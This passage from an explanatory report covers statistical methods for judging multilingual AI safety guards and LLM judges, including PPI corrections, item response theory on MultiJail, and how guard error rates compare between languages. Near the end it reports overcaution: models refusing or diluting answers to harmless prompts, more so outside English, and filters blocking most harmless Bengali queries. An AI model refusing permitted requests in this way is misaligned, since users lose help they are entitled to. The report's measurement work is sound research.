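| 100 human labels alone | 40% | 9.6 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 38% | 17 points |
| PPI | 39% | 9.7 points |
| PPI++ | 39.5% | 8.4 points |

Using the judge's labels alone gives the narrowest margin of error but the worst estimate. Ordinary PPI corrects the bias but is no more precise than using the human labels alone, while PPI++ is slightly more precise. The Rogan–Gladen correction is much less precise than either version of PPI. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples of this kind, and that for yes-or-no labels, no estimator can improve on PPI++ without further assumptions.

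The most important condition for PPI is that the human-labelled items are a random sample of the items the team wants to know about. If speakers skip long or confusing answers, the average gap describes only the answers they labelled. The human labels also have to be right, because PPI counts every disagreement as the judge's mistake. Finally, the team can't use the same items to adjust the judge's instructions, even informally, because the judge's measured errors would then be smaller than its errors on new items. Arawjo compares this kind of adjustment to p-hacking.

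Rogan–Gladen is more flexible about sampling. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* points out that it still works when the calibration sample and the test set have different shares of harmful items, so a team could calibrate on a sample that is half harmful. But this holds only if the judge's error rates depend only on whether an item is harmful. A calibration sample full of blatant requests would overestimate recall on subtle ones.

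### How many labels the judge saves

The value of a judge under PPI++ depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its labels and the human ones. Arawjo gives the number of human labels that would be equally informative without a judge:

effective labels = labels / [1 − ρ² × (1 − labels/all items)].

In the example, ρ² is about 0.26, so the 100 human labels give an estimate about as precise as 131 would without the judge. In Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a ρ² of 0.4 multiplied the effective number of human labels by about 1.5, and one with 0.6 multiplied it by about 2.3. At 0.2, there was almost no gain in the worst cases, and Arawjo recommends not using a judge with a ρ² below 0.2. For yes-or-no labels, a ρ² of 0.4 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, and 0.2 to about 0.43.

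Arawjo advises at least 30 human labels per condition, which here would mean per language and chat model, and reports no results below 15. Thirty labels are enough to use the method, but the estimate will still be imprecise. At a ρ² of 0.4, they give at most the precision that 50 labels would give without the method, and the interval at the start of this section shows how uncertain an estimate from 50 labels is.

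Harm rates present a further difficulty, because ρ² falls when harmful items are rare, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. For yes-or-no labels,

ρ² = true × (1 − true) × (recall − false positive rate)² / [observed × (1 − observed)].

The table applies this to a judge with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05.

| Share of items that are harmful | ρ² | Most that each human label can be worth |
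|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.72 | 3.6 labels |
| 10% | 0.56 | 2.3 labels |
| 1% | 0.13 | 1.15 labels |

A judge that more than triples the value of human labels on a balanced test set is nearly useless for estimating the harm rate in ordinary traffic, because most of the items it flags there are false alarms.

When researchers compare two chat models, the judge needs to score the difference between their answers accurately. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that the share of labels saved is then roughly the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences. They tested this on machine translation, not safety. As with guards, using the same source texts for both systems was nearly always more efficient, and using different texts raised the variance by between 11% and 167% on average, depending on the dataset. They also found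 that the standard PPI significance test can give too many false findings when there are few human labels, and they offer a permutation test as an alternative.

These methods still matter when the judge agrees well with people. Labeling more items shrinks the margin of error but not the judge's bias, so a large test can make a small bias look like a clear result. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a kappa of 0.81, in the same range as those in the safety studies discussed earlier, produced false findings of a difference about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. One of Gao and colleagues' automatic metrics gave 95% intervals that contained the true value only about 30% of the time.

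If the judge and speakers agree on every answer in a small labelled sample, such as 30 answers, PPI assumes the judge makes no errors, so its interval is far too narrow. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items, one that the judge wrongly flags and one that it wrongly passes, and disclosing the addition. GPT-5.2's perfect scores in Arabic, Korean and Swahili, each on 30 answers, would need a similar correction.

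### Testing against a limit

Sometimes a team only needs to know whether the harm rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into the rate at which the judge would flag answers if the harm rate were exactly at the limit, then lowers that rate to allow for uncertainty about the judge. For a limit of 25% and the judge from the running example, the converted limit is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 22.5%. With 10,000 judge labels and a calibration sample of 25 harmful and 75 safe answers, the allowance lowers this to about 16.6%.

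A chat model would need a true harm rate of about 13% to have an even chance of passing. If the team ignored the judge and tested the 100 human labels directly, a true rate of about 18% would be enough. Using the judge again makes the test harder to pass, which is consistent with Feng and colleagues' finding that their test beats human labels alone only when the judge is good enough. In their experiments, PPI-based tests usually had more power than their own method, but their method has the advantage of showing how good a judge would have to be, which can help a team decide whether to look for a better one.

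### Choosing which items to label

Nearly all everyday messages are safe, so labeling a random sample wastes most of the speakers' time. One remedy is to group the messages by the guard's verdict, label some from each group, and reweight the results. Suppose a guard has processed 10,000 messages, and speakers label 150 from each group.

| | Messages | Labelled | Harmful in the sample | Estimated harmful in the group |
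|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 150 | 60 | 400 |
| Let through | 9,000 | 150 | 3 | 180 |

The estimated recall is 400/580, or 69%. Without reweighting, it would be 60/63, or 95%, because the sample includes a far larger share of the flagged messages than of the others. Reweighting also lowers the false positive rate from 38% to 6%. Precision is 40% either way because it depends only on the flagged messages.

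The recall estimate is uncertain because it depends on only three harmful messages found among the 150 labelled messages that the guard let through. The Wilson interval for 3 out of 150 is 0.7% to 5.7%, so the guard may have missed between about 60 and 510 harmful messages. Even if it caught exactly 400, recall could be anywhere from 44% to 87%. Dividing the labels equally between flagged and unflagged messages gives a good estimate of precision, but estimates recall no better than a simple random sample would. The best split for recall would be about 45 flagged and 255 unflagged messages, and the margin of error would still be about 20 percentage points.

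A second model can help by picking out suspicious messages that the guard let through. Suppose it marks 1,000 of the 9,000 as suspicious, and these include 150 of the 180 misses. With 50 labels for flagged messages, 100 for suspicious ones and 150 for the rest, the margin falls to about 14 points. Without the second model, reaching that margin would take nearly twice as many labels. The 14-point figure is somewhat optimistic, because speakers would often find no harmful messages among the 150 they label from the rest. They still have to label some of these messages, or the estimate would assume that the two models never miss the same message. That assumption is particularly risky if both models learned the language from the same translated data.

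Researchers can also divide items into equal-sized groups by a judge's confidence, then estimate the harm rate and the judge's errors separately in each group. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses this method and reports a mean squared error up to about 30% lower than that of the best competing method, with the largest gains when human labels are scarce.

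For a Rogan–Gladen calibration sample, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests starting with about ten harmful and ten safe items, then labelling more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty. But nobody knows which items are harmful until people label them. A team that uses the judge's verdicts to find likely candidates has to reweight the sample, or the judge's recall will look too high for the same reason the guard's 95% does.

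### Bounds from parallel prompts

Some teams have no human labels in the language at all, but they may still have parallel prompts, versions of the same prompt in English and the new language. If translation has preserved the correct label and the guard gives different verdicts on the two versions, exactly one verdict is wrong. If the verdicts match, both are right or both are wrong. With d for the share of prompts on which the verdicts differ and w for the share on which both are wrong,

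error in the new language = d − English error + 2w.

The team can measure d but doesn't know w, which can be anything from zero to the whole English error rate. If the English error rate is 10% and d is 25%, the error rate in the new language lies between 15%, when the guard is never wrong in both languages at once, and 35%, when every English error recurs in the new language. In general, the two error rates differ by at most d and add up to at least d. The first limit gives the minimum accuracy stated earlier for a judge model. The second gives a maximum, so this guard is right at most 85% of the time in the new language.

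The bounds are useful only when the parallel prompts have no labels, because a team with labelled English versions could carry the labels over and calculate the error rate directly. More realistically, a company might translate a sample of its unlabelled English messages and know the guard's English error rate from a separate labelled sample of the same traffic.

In practice, translation errors and sampling error widen the range. If translation changes 3% of the correct labels, as the human check of PolyGuard suggests, the range becomes 12% to 38%. If the company also measured d on 200 prompts, the Wilson interval for d is about 20% to 31%, and the range grows to roughly 7% to 44%. The company could still conclude from the first range that the guard does worse in the new language than in English, but not from the second, which includes the English error rate of 10%.

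### Consistency in English and Farsi

Mozilla.ai, a company that builds open-source AI tools, ran a consistency check on three guardrails. The test, *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, combines Roya Pakzad's work on AI safety in humanitarian settings with guardrail software by Daniel Nissani. It uses 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials handling their cases might ask, each in English and in a checked Farsi translation. Three chat models answered all 60 versions. Each guardrail then judged every answer twice for compliance with a written policy, once with the policy in English and once with it in Farsi.

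The answer is identical both times, so the correct verdict should be too. GPT-5-nano, which gives a yes-or-no verdict, gave different verdicts on 10% to 21% of the answers, depending on the chat model. Where 21% of the verdicts differed, its error rates with the two policies must add up to at least 21%, so at least one of them is above 10%. Another guardrail, Glider, scored answers on a five-point scale, and its two scores differed by two points or more in 36% to 53% of cases.

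The third, FlowJudge, changed its score that much in at most 3.3% of cases. But it was also lenient, and a guardrail that approves nearly everything will be consistent in any language. FlowJudge's scores for Mistral Small's Farsi answers averaged 4.65 out of 5 with the English policy and 4.82 with the Farsi one, while the human annotator's averaged 3.55.

The English policy was sometimes less reliable than the Farsi one. Of Mistral Small's 30 English answers, GPT-5-nano rejected 11 with the English policy and 3 with the Farsi one, while the annotator rejected none. A team that treated the English policy's verdicts as correct would have wrongly concluded that the Farsi policy was less accurate.

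These figures concern the language of the policy, so a team can't use them as d in the formula for parallel prompts. The chat models also wrote different answers to the English and Farsi questions, so differences between the answers' scores may be justified. The study had only one annotator. It also repeated the test only for GPT-5-nano, so some of Glider's changes could be random variation between runs.

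### Assuming limits on the judge's errors

A judge model's labels alone aren't enough to determine the true harm rate. A judge that flags 30% of the answers may be perfect, or it may be missing half the harmful ones. A team can still assume ranges for the judge's recall and specificity and see how much the estimated harm rate varies. With 30% of answers flagged, recall between 0.5 and 0.8, and specificity between 0.85 and 0.95, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a true harm rate between 23% and 56%. Labelling more answers with the same judge wouldn't narrow this range, because it comes from the assumed recall and specificity.

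With a few human labels, the range can come from data. Shen and colleagues calculate a 75% interval for the judge's recall and another for its false positive rate, then find the harm rate that best fits all the labels while keeping both within their intervals. If the judge caught 8 of 10 harmful answers, for example, the estimate of its recall has to stay between about 60% and 88%. These limits keep a small, unrepresentative sample from producing an extreme estimate, but they introduce some bias whenever the true value lies outside the interval, which happens fairly often with a 75% interval. Without dividing the items into groups, the method reduced mean squared error only modestly, by up to about 9% compared with other methods.

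Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) examine in *LLMs Judging LLMs* what a team can learn about the ranking of several chat models without human labels. For yes-or-no labels, they reach the same conclusion as the earlier algebra, that the ranking is correct if the judge is better than chance and makes the same errors on every model. They prove that this no longer holds with three or more grades, because two patterns of judge error can fit the same grades equally well but imply opposite rankings, however many answers the judge has graded.

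One method starts from a range of plausible judge errors, calculates how likely each ranking is, and repeats the calculation with weaker assumptions. The rankings held up on benchmarks of science questions and summaries, but not on one of difficult mathematics problems. For safety tests, the method's proof supports asking whether an answer is harmful rather than averaging scores on a scale, such as GPT-5.2's scores from 0 to 5.

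## Comparing scores between languages

Suppose a guard catches 80% of the harmful prompts in an English test set and 65% in a Wolof one. The guard may be worse at Wolof, but four other things could also lower the score:

- The Wolof prompts may be harder, for example because speakers wrote subtler requests.
- Translation may have made some harmful prompts harmless.
- The Wolof annotators may have followed a stricter policy and labelled borderline prompts as harmful.
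- If a judge model supplied the labels, it may have made more mistakes in Wolof.

A team can test some of these explanations by working out how large each effect would have to be to cause the drop. If the guard's false positive rate is 10%, translation alone would explain the drop only if it had made about 21% of the harmful prompts harmless. In PolyGuard's human check, only about 3% of labels changed, so translation is unlikely to be the whole cause. Stricter labelling would also have to affect about 21% of the prompts, which is more plausible because annotators often disagree that much about what counts as harmful.

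### How better labels can reverse the order

Labels can even make a language with very little data look easier than English. Mustafa and Wu describe results from HASOC, a hate speech detection competition, for Assamese, Bengali, Bodo and English. Bodo has the fewest resources of the four, but its best system had an F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.81 for English. The Bodo annotators also agreed with each other much more, with a kappa of 0.63 compared with 0.37 for English.

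That difference in agreement could account for the gap. Suppose that three people labelled each post, that half the posts were hateful, and that the annotators' errors were independent. The kappas then imply that about 10% of the English majority labels were wrong, but only 3% of the Bodo ones. A system that was right 89% of the time in both languages would have a measured accuracy of 81% in English and 87% in Bodo. (These are accuracies, not F1 scores, and the real datasets may not fit the assumptions.)

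The Bodo posts were also the easiest on average, which would raise both the annotators' agreement and the systems' scores. So Bodo's higher scores are weak evidence that the systems understood Bodo better than English. They do show that a team can't infer a guard's accuracy from how much data a language has.

### What an average hides

An average over languages combines all these causes and can misrepresent how a guard performs in each language. WildGuard's F1 scores on RabakBench ranged from 78.9 in Singlish to 2.3 in Tamil, averaging 47 over the four languages. A guard that scored 47 in every language would have the same average but fail different users. Mustafa and Wu point to a similar gap on the same benchmark, where Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 66.5 in Singlish and 0.06 in Chinese.

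Pooling results across models or types of harm can also hide a difference between languages. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) tested two chat models, Jais-70B and ALLaM, in English and Arabic on two kinds of unwanted content, harmful and offensive. Across both models and both kinds, the models produced unwanted content in 57.2% of 292 results in English and 54.8% of 292 in Arabic, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But Jais-70B's rate for offensive content was 76.7% in English and 58.9% in Arabic.

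The study attributes the small overall difference to opposing effects, since Jais-70B's rate for harmful content rose from 61.6% to 65.8%. That rise is only three prompts out of 73, so it could easily be chance. The fall in offensive content is better supported, at 13 prompts out of 73. It seems more likely that the overall difference is small because it combines one real difference with three groups of results that changed little.

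### Splitting a score into its causes

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate some of these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In an exam, the theory estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here, the pupils are chat models, the questions are harmful prompts, and a right answer is a safe one. The probability that a chat model gives a safe answer to a prompt in a given language is

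P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The terms are as follows.

| Term | Varies with | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Chat model | The model's general safety |
| δ | Chat model and language | How much safer or less safe the model is in this language than in English |
| β | Prompt | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
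| γ | Language | A change in difficulty shared by all prompts in the language |
| τ | Prompt and language | The remainder, or extra difficulty of this prompt in this language |
| α | Prompt | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero. If a chat model has θ = 2 and a prompt has β = −1 and α = 1, the sum in the square brackets is 3, so the model answers safely 95% of the time. If, in Swahili, the model is slightly less safe (δ = −0.5), the language is slightly harder (γ = 0.3), and this prompt is much harder (τ = 1.2), the sum falls to 1 and the probability of a safe answer falls to 73%.

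Without the remainder, the probability in Swahili would be 90%. Most of the 22-point drop therefore comes from this one prompt, which would not be clear from the harm rate alone. A sensible next step would be to have a Swahili speaker read the prompt.

A large remainder, τ, could come from a mistranslation, a reference that means little in the target culture, or a judge that misreads answers to that prompt, and the value of τ alone isn't enough to tell which.

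### Why the model needs anchors

The data can't determine all of these terms without further assumptions. If γ rises by 0.5 and every τ in that language falls by 0.5, the predicted probabilities stay the same. No number of additional answers could therefore show whether the language as a whole is harder or each prompt happens to be harder.

Exam designers face the same problem when pupils do worse on a translated exam. They solve it with anchor items, which are questions they have reason to think are equally hard in both versions. If pupils also do worse on the anchors, the exam's questions aren't the main reason. In the safety model, anchors are prompts whose remainder is close to zero in every language, so any difference between languages that they share comes from the language or the chat models.

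Zhang and colleagues had to find anchors in the same data. They first dropped prompts that models nearly always or almost never handled safely. For each prompt left, they used a standard statistic to compare results in English with results in every other language, then chose the 40 prompts with the smallest average difference as anchors. They also assumed that most other remainders were small, though their statistical model allowed a few to be large.

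A stricter traditional method of choosing anchors found none, because a prompt that behaved the same in one pair of languages often didn't in another. The 40 anchor prompts are only approximately stable. In a separate check, the average anchor showed signs of inconsistent behaviour in three of the nine other languages, compared with 5.6 for the average non-anchor prompt.

The researchers also tested their selection method on simulated data in which they knew the right anchors. When half of the prompts were faulty, with equal numbers made harder and easier, only 4% of the chosen anchors were faulty. When all the faulty prompts had become harder, 60% of the chosen anchors were faulty, which is worse than picking at random. This is a concern for low-resource languages, where poor translations could shift many prompts in the same direction. When the mix of harder and easier prompts was based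 on estimates from the real data, 27% of the chosen anchors were faulty, but those estimates depend on the original anchors.

Anchors leave a second ambiguity. If every chat model's δ in a language rises by the same amount as γ, the predictions stay the same. So we can't tell from the data whether the language is harder or all the chat models are less safe in it, and the answer depends on the statistical model's starting assumptions. Differences between chat models in the same language are more trustworthy because adding the same amount to every δ doesn't change them.

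*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) examines the related problem of whether a benchmark's items keep the same order of difficulty in all its language versions. Researchers have long checked psychological questionnaires for this consistency, but according to the paper, no one is known to have applied such checks systematically to language model benchmarks.

### Which models were least safe in English

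Zhang and colleagues used MultiJail, which has 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages. They tested 61 model configurations and collected ten answers per prompt from each, about 1.9 million in total. They graded the answers with GPT-5.2, which they had checked against human labels.

Models are usually found to be less safe in low-resource languages, but 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English. This exception is narrower than it sounds, because the configurations come from only 16 models, each run with up to four settings for how random its answers were. The 22 include all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. When the researchers counted each model once, six of the 16 were least safe in English.

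Grok's harm rate was much higher in English (22.0%) than in Bengali (12.3%). This difference made English the least safe language in the pooled data, even though 39 of the configurations did worse in another language. GPT models often had their highest harm rate in Swahili or Javanese, but a reader who saw only the pooled figures could wrongly conclude that these models were safer in those languages than in English.

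Between 19 and 22 configurations were still least safe in English when each of the other nine languages replaced English as the reference. On XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, but compared with MultiJail, eight GPT configurations joined the group and eight Grok ones left it. So the result isn't specific to MultiJail, but which models do worst in English depends partly on the test.

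One possible explanation is that harmful prompts written in English work best in English. XSafety is a useful check on this because its prompts probably weren't all written in English first. *All Languages Matter* reports that XSafety's builders removed sentences tied to Chinese culture from their source material before giving it to professional translators. The differences between model families also count against this explanation, since every model received the same prompts.

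### Bad translations matter most at the extremes

Translation quality, as scored automatically, explained only about 1% of the variation in the remainders (τ). The scores' correlation with τ was about −0.10, and squaring a correlation gives the share of variation explained. Automatic scores are poor measures of translation quality, particularly in Chinese, where their correlation with native speakers' ratings averaged 0.09. But the speakers' own ratings correlated even more weakly with τ.

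Bad translations made prompts harder, but there were too few of them to explain much of the overall variation. Native speakers rated 945 prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and found 40 of them poor or unintelligible and another 66 noticeably flawed. The average remainder was 0.58 for the 40 worst and 0.13 for the good translations.

Mistranslations did produce some of the most extreme results. Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations among the prompts with the largest remainders, compared with about two expected by chance. In one, a question about how to hot-wire a car became a question in Bengali about how to warm one up. Models should answer the Bengali question, but the test counted their answers as unsafe 57% of the time. Another Bengali prompt mistranslated illegal drugs as medicine.

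The car prompt also distorts the researchers' broader finding that large remainders are most common for physical crimes, with theft at the top. Theft has 18 of the 100 largest remainders, averaging 4.0. Eight of the 18 are the car prompt in different languages, and without them the average falls to about 2.1, near the bottom of the list of categories. The evidence that theft in general transfers badly between languages is therefore weak.

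The same prompt stands out in so many languages that the English version may be part of the reason. "Hot-wire" is a specific English term for starting a car without the key, so a model may recognise the crime more easily in English than in a translation that explains it in ordinary words. Every remainder is relative to English, so unusual English wording can look like a problem in all the other languages.

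Good translations can have large remainders too. Native speakers looked at 30 such cases and thought cultural differences might explain 12 of them, including prompts about US Social Security numbers and the FBI. Judge errors may also contribute. Three judge models disagreed about whether an answer was safe 17.7% of the time for the 100 prompts with the most extreme remainders, compared with 9.8% for the rest.

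### What carries over to guards

These results measure how chat models respond to harmful prompts, so they don't show which languages guards handle badly. But the faults in MultiJail's prompts also affect guard scores, because a guard that correctly let the Bengali car prompt through would be marked wrong.

Researchers could use the same model for guards by replacing "safe answer" with "correct verdict". They would have to analyse harmful and safe prompts separately, or a guard that flagged everything would appear excellent on a test like MultiJail. They would also have to check that one ability is enough to describe a guard, because a guard trained mostly on hate speech might detect slurs well but self-harm badly. Zhang and colleagues found that chat models that refused one type of harm generally refused the others, but this was clear only on MultiJail and borderline on XSafety.

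The full model also needs many guards because it has so many terms to estimate. A team with only a few guards could look for prompts that most of them classify correctly in English but wrongly in the new language. If 11 of 13 guards catch a prompt in English and only one catches its Tamil version, a Tamil speaker should check that translation first. If the translation is fine, the guards share a real weakness.

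The item response model can also make predictions about a language with no results. When Zhang and colleagues left out one language at a time, the model rated a randomly chosen safe answer as more likely to be safe than a randomly chosen harmful one 87.5% of the time. Using only each chat model's average harm rate gave 70%. These predictions could help a team decide what to test first, but they can't replace a test set. They use no information about τ in the new language, so they can't account for a mistranslation there.

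### Answers that only look safe

A chat model that doesn't understand a harmful request usually can't help with it, and this counts as a success in a harm rate. Azime and colleagues call such a response "incidental non-assistance". They often found it in African languages, where models gave incoherent, incomplete or irrelevant answers instead of refusing.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok's harm rates were lower outside English because it had failed to understand some prompts. They used GPT-4.1-mini to look for signs of this and found them in 2.2% of Grok's answers in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali combined. If such failures were wrongly counted as safe, excluding them would raise the harm rate. The last column of the table gives the share of all answers that would have to be failures of this kind for the harm rate among the rest to equal the English 22.0%.

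| Language | Answers showing incomprehension | Harm rate | Corrected harm rate | Failures needed to match English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Javanese | 4.0% | 15.4% | 16.1% | 30% |
| Swahili | 1.8% | 14.7% | 15.0% | 33% |
| Bengali | 0.7% | 12.3% | 12.5% | 44% |
| English | 0.6% | 22.0% | 22.3% | – |

Incomprehension is unlikely to explain why Grok was less safe in English, even if the audit missed most failures. The true number of failures in Javanese would have to be more than seven times the number the audit found to account for the difference.

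The two studies are compatible because they cover different models and mostly different languages. Grok is a large commercial model, while the models in AfriGuard vary widely in how well they write African languages. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 86 out of 100 for language quality and GPT-OSS 20B scored 6. Apart from English, Swahili is the only language in both studies, and it has far more text online than the other nine African languages in AfriGuard. Oppong and colleagues also found that the models they tested often repeated themselves, copied the prompt or invented content in Twi, but were more stable in Swahili.

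The definitions differ too. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as understood if it engaged with the content at all. Azime and colleagues also counted incomplete answers and answers in the wrong language as failures, so a garbled reply on the right subject could count as a failure in AfriGuard but not in the Grok audit.

Other studies also suggest that failed answers are common when a model handles a language badly. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), two Llama models and Aya 101 never refused a Yoruba prompt but refused many English ones. The study attributes much of the low measured harm in Yoruba to poor comprehension. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood the prompts well and gave few harmful answers in any of the three languages tested, so a model can be both competent and safe in Yoruba.

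*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) separates the two explanations more directly. Failed answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0% in lower-resource languages, while refusals stayed at about 25%. The study also checked which requests the models understood. For models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the harm rate on understood requests was about the same in lower-resource languages, at 71.0% compared with 67.9%. On requests they didn't understand, it fell from 63.8% to 53.7%. A fall in the overall harm rate could therefore come entirely from requests the models didn't understand.

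Counting off-target answers separately from harmful ones also changes how languages compare. *TukaBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, found many more off-target answers in Igbo than in Chichewa, although it places both in its lowest resource group. Results were worse in lower-resource languages, as expected, only when the researchers added harmful and off-target answers together. The sum is a useful measure of how often a model fails to respond properly, but reports should also give the two rates separately, since only harmful answers put others at risk.

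It is harder to tell when a guard doesn't understand a language than when a chat model doesn't. A chat model that doesn't understand Twi may produce visible nonsense, but a guard still outputs "safe" or "unsafe". If it usually answers "safe", its errors look like missed harm, and if it usually answers "unsafe", it shows excellent recall despite not understanding the text.

### Why both error rates matter

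A system can look safer in one language because it blocks more of everything in that language. Mustafa and Wu report that in LinguaSafe's tests, Claude was less likely to give harmful answers in Arabic and Thai than in English, but more likely to reject harmless requests. A comparison based only on harmful prompts would show better performance in Arabic and Thai and miss the extra rejections.

MultiJail can't show this trade-off because its builders meant all its prompts to be harmful. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the English versions, it rated 45 of the 315 prompts as mostly or entirely harmless. One asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details, and a chat model that refuses to answer it gets credit for safety.

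Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured more directly how much helpfulness users lose to safety training. They gave harmless prompts that look dangerous to four chat models and to versions of those models with most of their refusal behaviour removed. A judge model chose the more helpful answer, and the loss was measured as the share of comparisons that the altered version won. Both versions received the same prompts in the same language, so a poor translation or a general weakness in Korean, for example, should affect both.

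Safety training generally made answers to harmless prompts lose more helpfulness in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai than in English. In many cases, it also reduced harmful answers by less than it did in English. Qwen3 lost little helpfulness in some of these languages, but Yoon and colleagues found that its safety training was having little effect there. On two of the three sets of harmless prompts, refusals explained little of the lost helpfulness. Much of the loss came from answers that were less detailed or less practical, which a count of refusals would miss.

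Over-refusal isn't always worse outside English. In *TukaBench*, models often refused close to half of the harmless prompts, with no clear difference between English and the African languages.

Filters that block text with high perplexity can fail much more severely. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts each successive word, and these filters are built on the assumption that unusual text is more likely to be an attack. But ordinary Bengali is also unusual to a model that has seen little of it. Mustafa and Wu cite tests in which such filters blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries and 97.9% of harmless queries that mixed languages.

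On a test set with only harmful Bengali prompts, this filter could look nearly perfect. But even if it caught every harmful query, its precision would be 1.1% when 1% of queries are harmful, compared with 1% for flagging queries at random.

Looking at both error rates also helps to show whether a guard is worse in a language or merely more or less cautious. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise, combines the two rates into a measure of how well the guard separates harmful from safe text:

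separation = z(recall) − z(false positive rate).

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.80) is 0.84. The formula assumes that the guard's scores for harmful and safe prompts follow bell curves of equal width. The table applies the formula to a guard in English and three invented languages.

| Language | Recall | False positive rate | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
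| English | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| A | 60% | 3% | 2.1 |
| B | 60% | 19% | 1.1 |
| C | 95% | 32% | 2.1 |

The guard separates harmful from safe text equally well in English, A and C. Recall alone would not show this, because it is equally low in A and B and highest in C. If the guard outputs a score, an operator could get similar results in English, A and C by choosing a different threshold for each. No threshold would bring B up to the English level, so the guard would need better training in B.

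Detecting the difference between A's false positive rate and the English rate takes about 190 safe prompts in each language, by the same standards as the earlier comparison of two guards.
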